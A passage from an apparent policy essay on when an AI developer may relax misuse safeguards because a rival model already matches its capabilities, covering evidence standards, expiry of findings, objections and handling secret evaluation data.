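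Some events should end a finding at once. The most important is a new version of the developer's own model, because a rival that matched the old version may not match the new one. Others are a change in the rival's safeguards, the withdrawal of its model and a revision of the threshold. Governments can also intervene. CNAS cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, and that the options included a ban on public release. A ban would not remove copies people already had, but a developer could no longer assume that the next Chinese model would be open too.

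An expiry date on a relaxed safeguard protects the public only if the developer can restore the safeguard. Developers cannot recall published weights, so an expiry date would not undo their release if the finding that justified it proved wrong. This is another reason to require stronger evidence for such a finding.

### Objections

Critics could say the process is too slow or the bar too high. BIS took nearly seven months after SEMI's claim to reach its finding, and an AI company might release several models in that time. In biology, the strongest evidence in the ladder would require laboratory trials with hundreds of volunteers for each model, so a developer could almost never meet the standard.

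Part of the delay is avoidable. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary tests of Kimi K3 a week after its release, because they already had the tasks and the scaffold. The paperwork needn't take long either. BIS's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* estimates 255 hours of work for each foreign availability claim, or a little over six weeks for one person.

An extra test is also often worth the wait. In the invented example, where C is nine times B, a developer with two independent positive results is 87 percent confident that the rival has crossed the threshold. Its expected loss is 0.87B if it holds back and 1.15B if it relaxes. If it runs a third test and relaxes only if the result is positive, the expected loss drops to 0.40B. The third test is worth running unless its expense and the loss from the delay together exceed about half of B.

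For biology, the objection is correct: a developer could hardly ever meet the standard, because the possible harm is so large and the available tests are so weak. A developer that finds this unacceptable should argue that the harm is smaller or pay for better trials.

Another objection is that a high bar imposes burdens without making anyone safer, because an attacker who is refused will use the rival's model. This is right when the claim about the rival's model is true, and the decision rule counts those needless burdens in B, but the objection doesn't help a developer that isn't sure whether the claim is true.

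Even if the claim is true, the developer's safeguards may achieve more than it suggests. Some attackers lack the hardware or skill to run an open-weight model but would use a convenient chatbot if it helped them. A developer can reasonably include these people when it estimates C. It can also loosen only the safeguards that the rival's model has made pointless, and keep monitoring for unusually dangerous users.

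Secrecy is the most difficult problem. Testers can't publish hazardous biology questions, developers won't share the details of unreleased models, and governments classify some of their evidence. A public finding might also draw attackers to the rival's model. Outsiders have to take developers' word for claims based on secret evidence, but many true claims will fail if developers can't rely on it.

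BIS deals with this by using classified data in its assessments and publishing the result and the main reasons. The 2015 notice described the visits in China without naming the companies. A developer could likewise publish the scores, the test conditions and the finding while keeping the tasks private, if a second body with access to the tasks repeats the tests and reports whether it agrees. Where no second body can get access, a developer should not relax its obligations. This would rule out most claims about closed and unreleased models, but the argument for matching those models is already weak because attackers have the least access to them.
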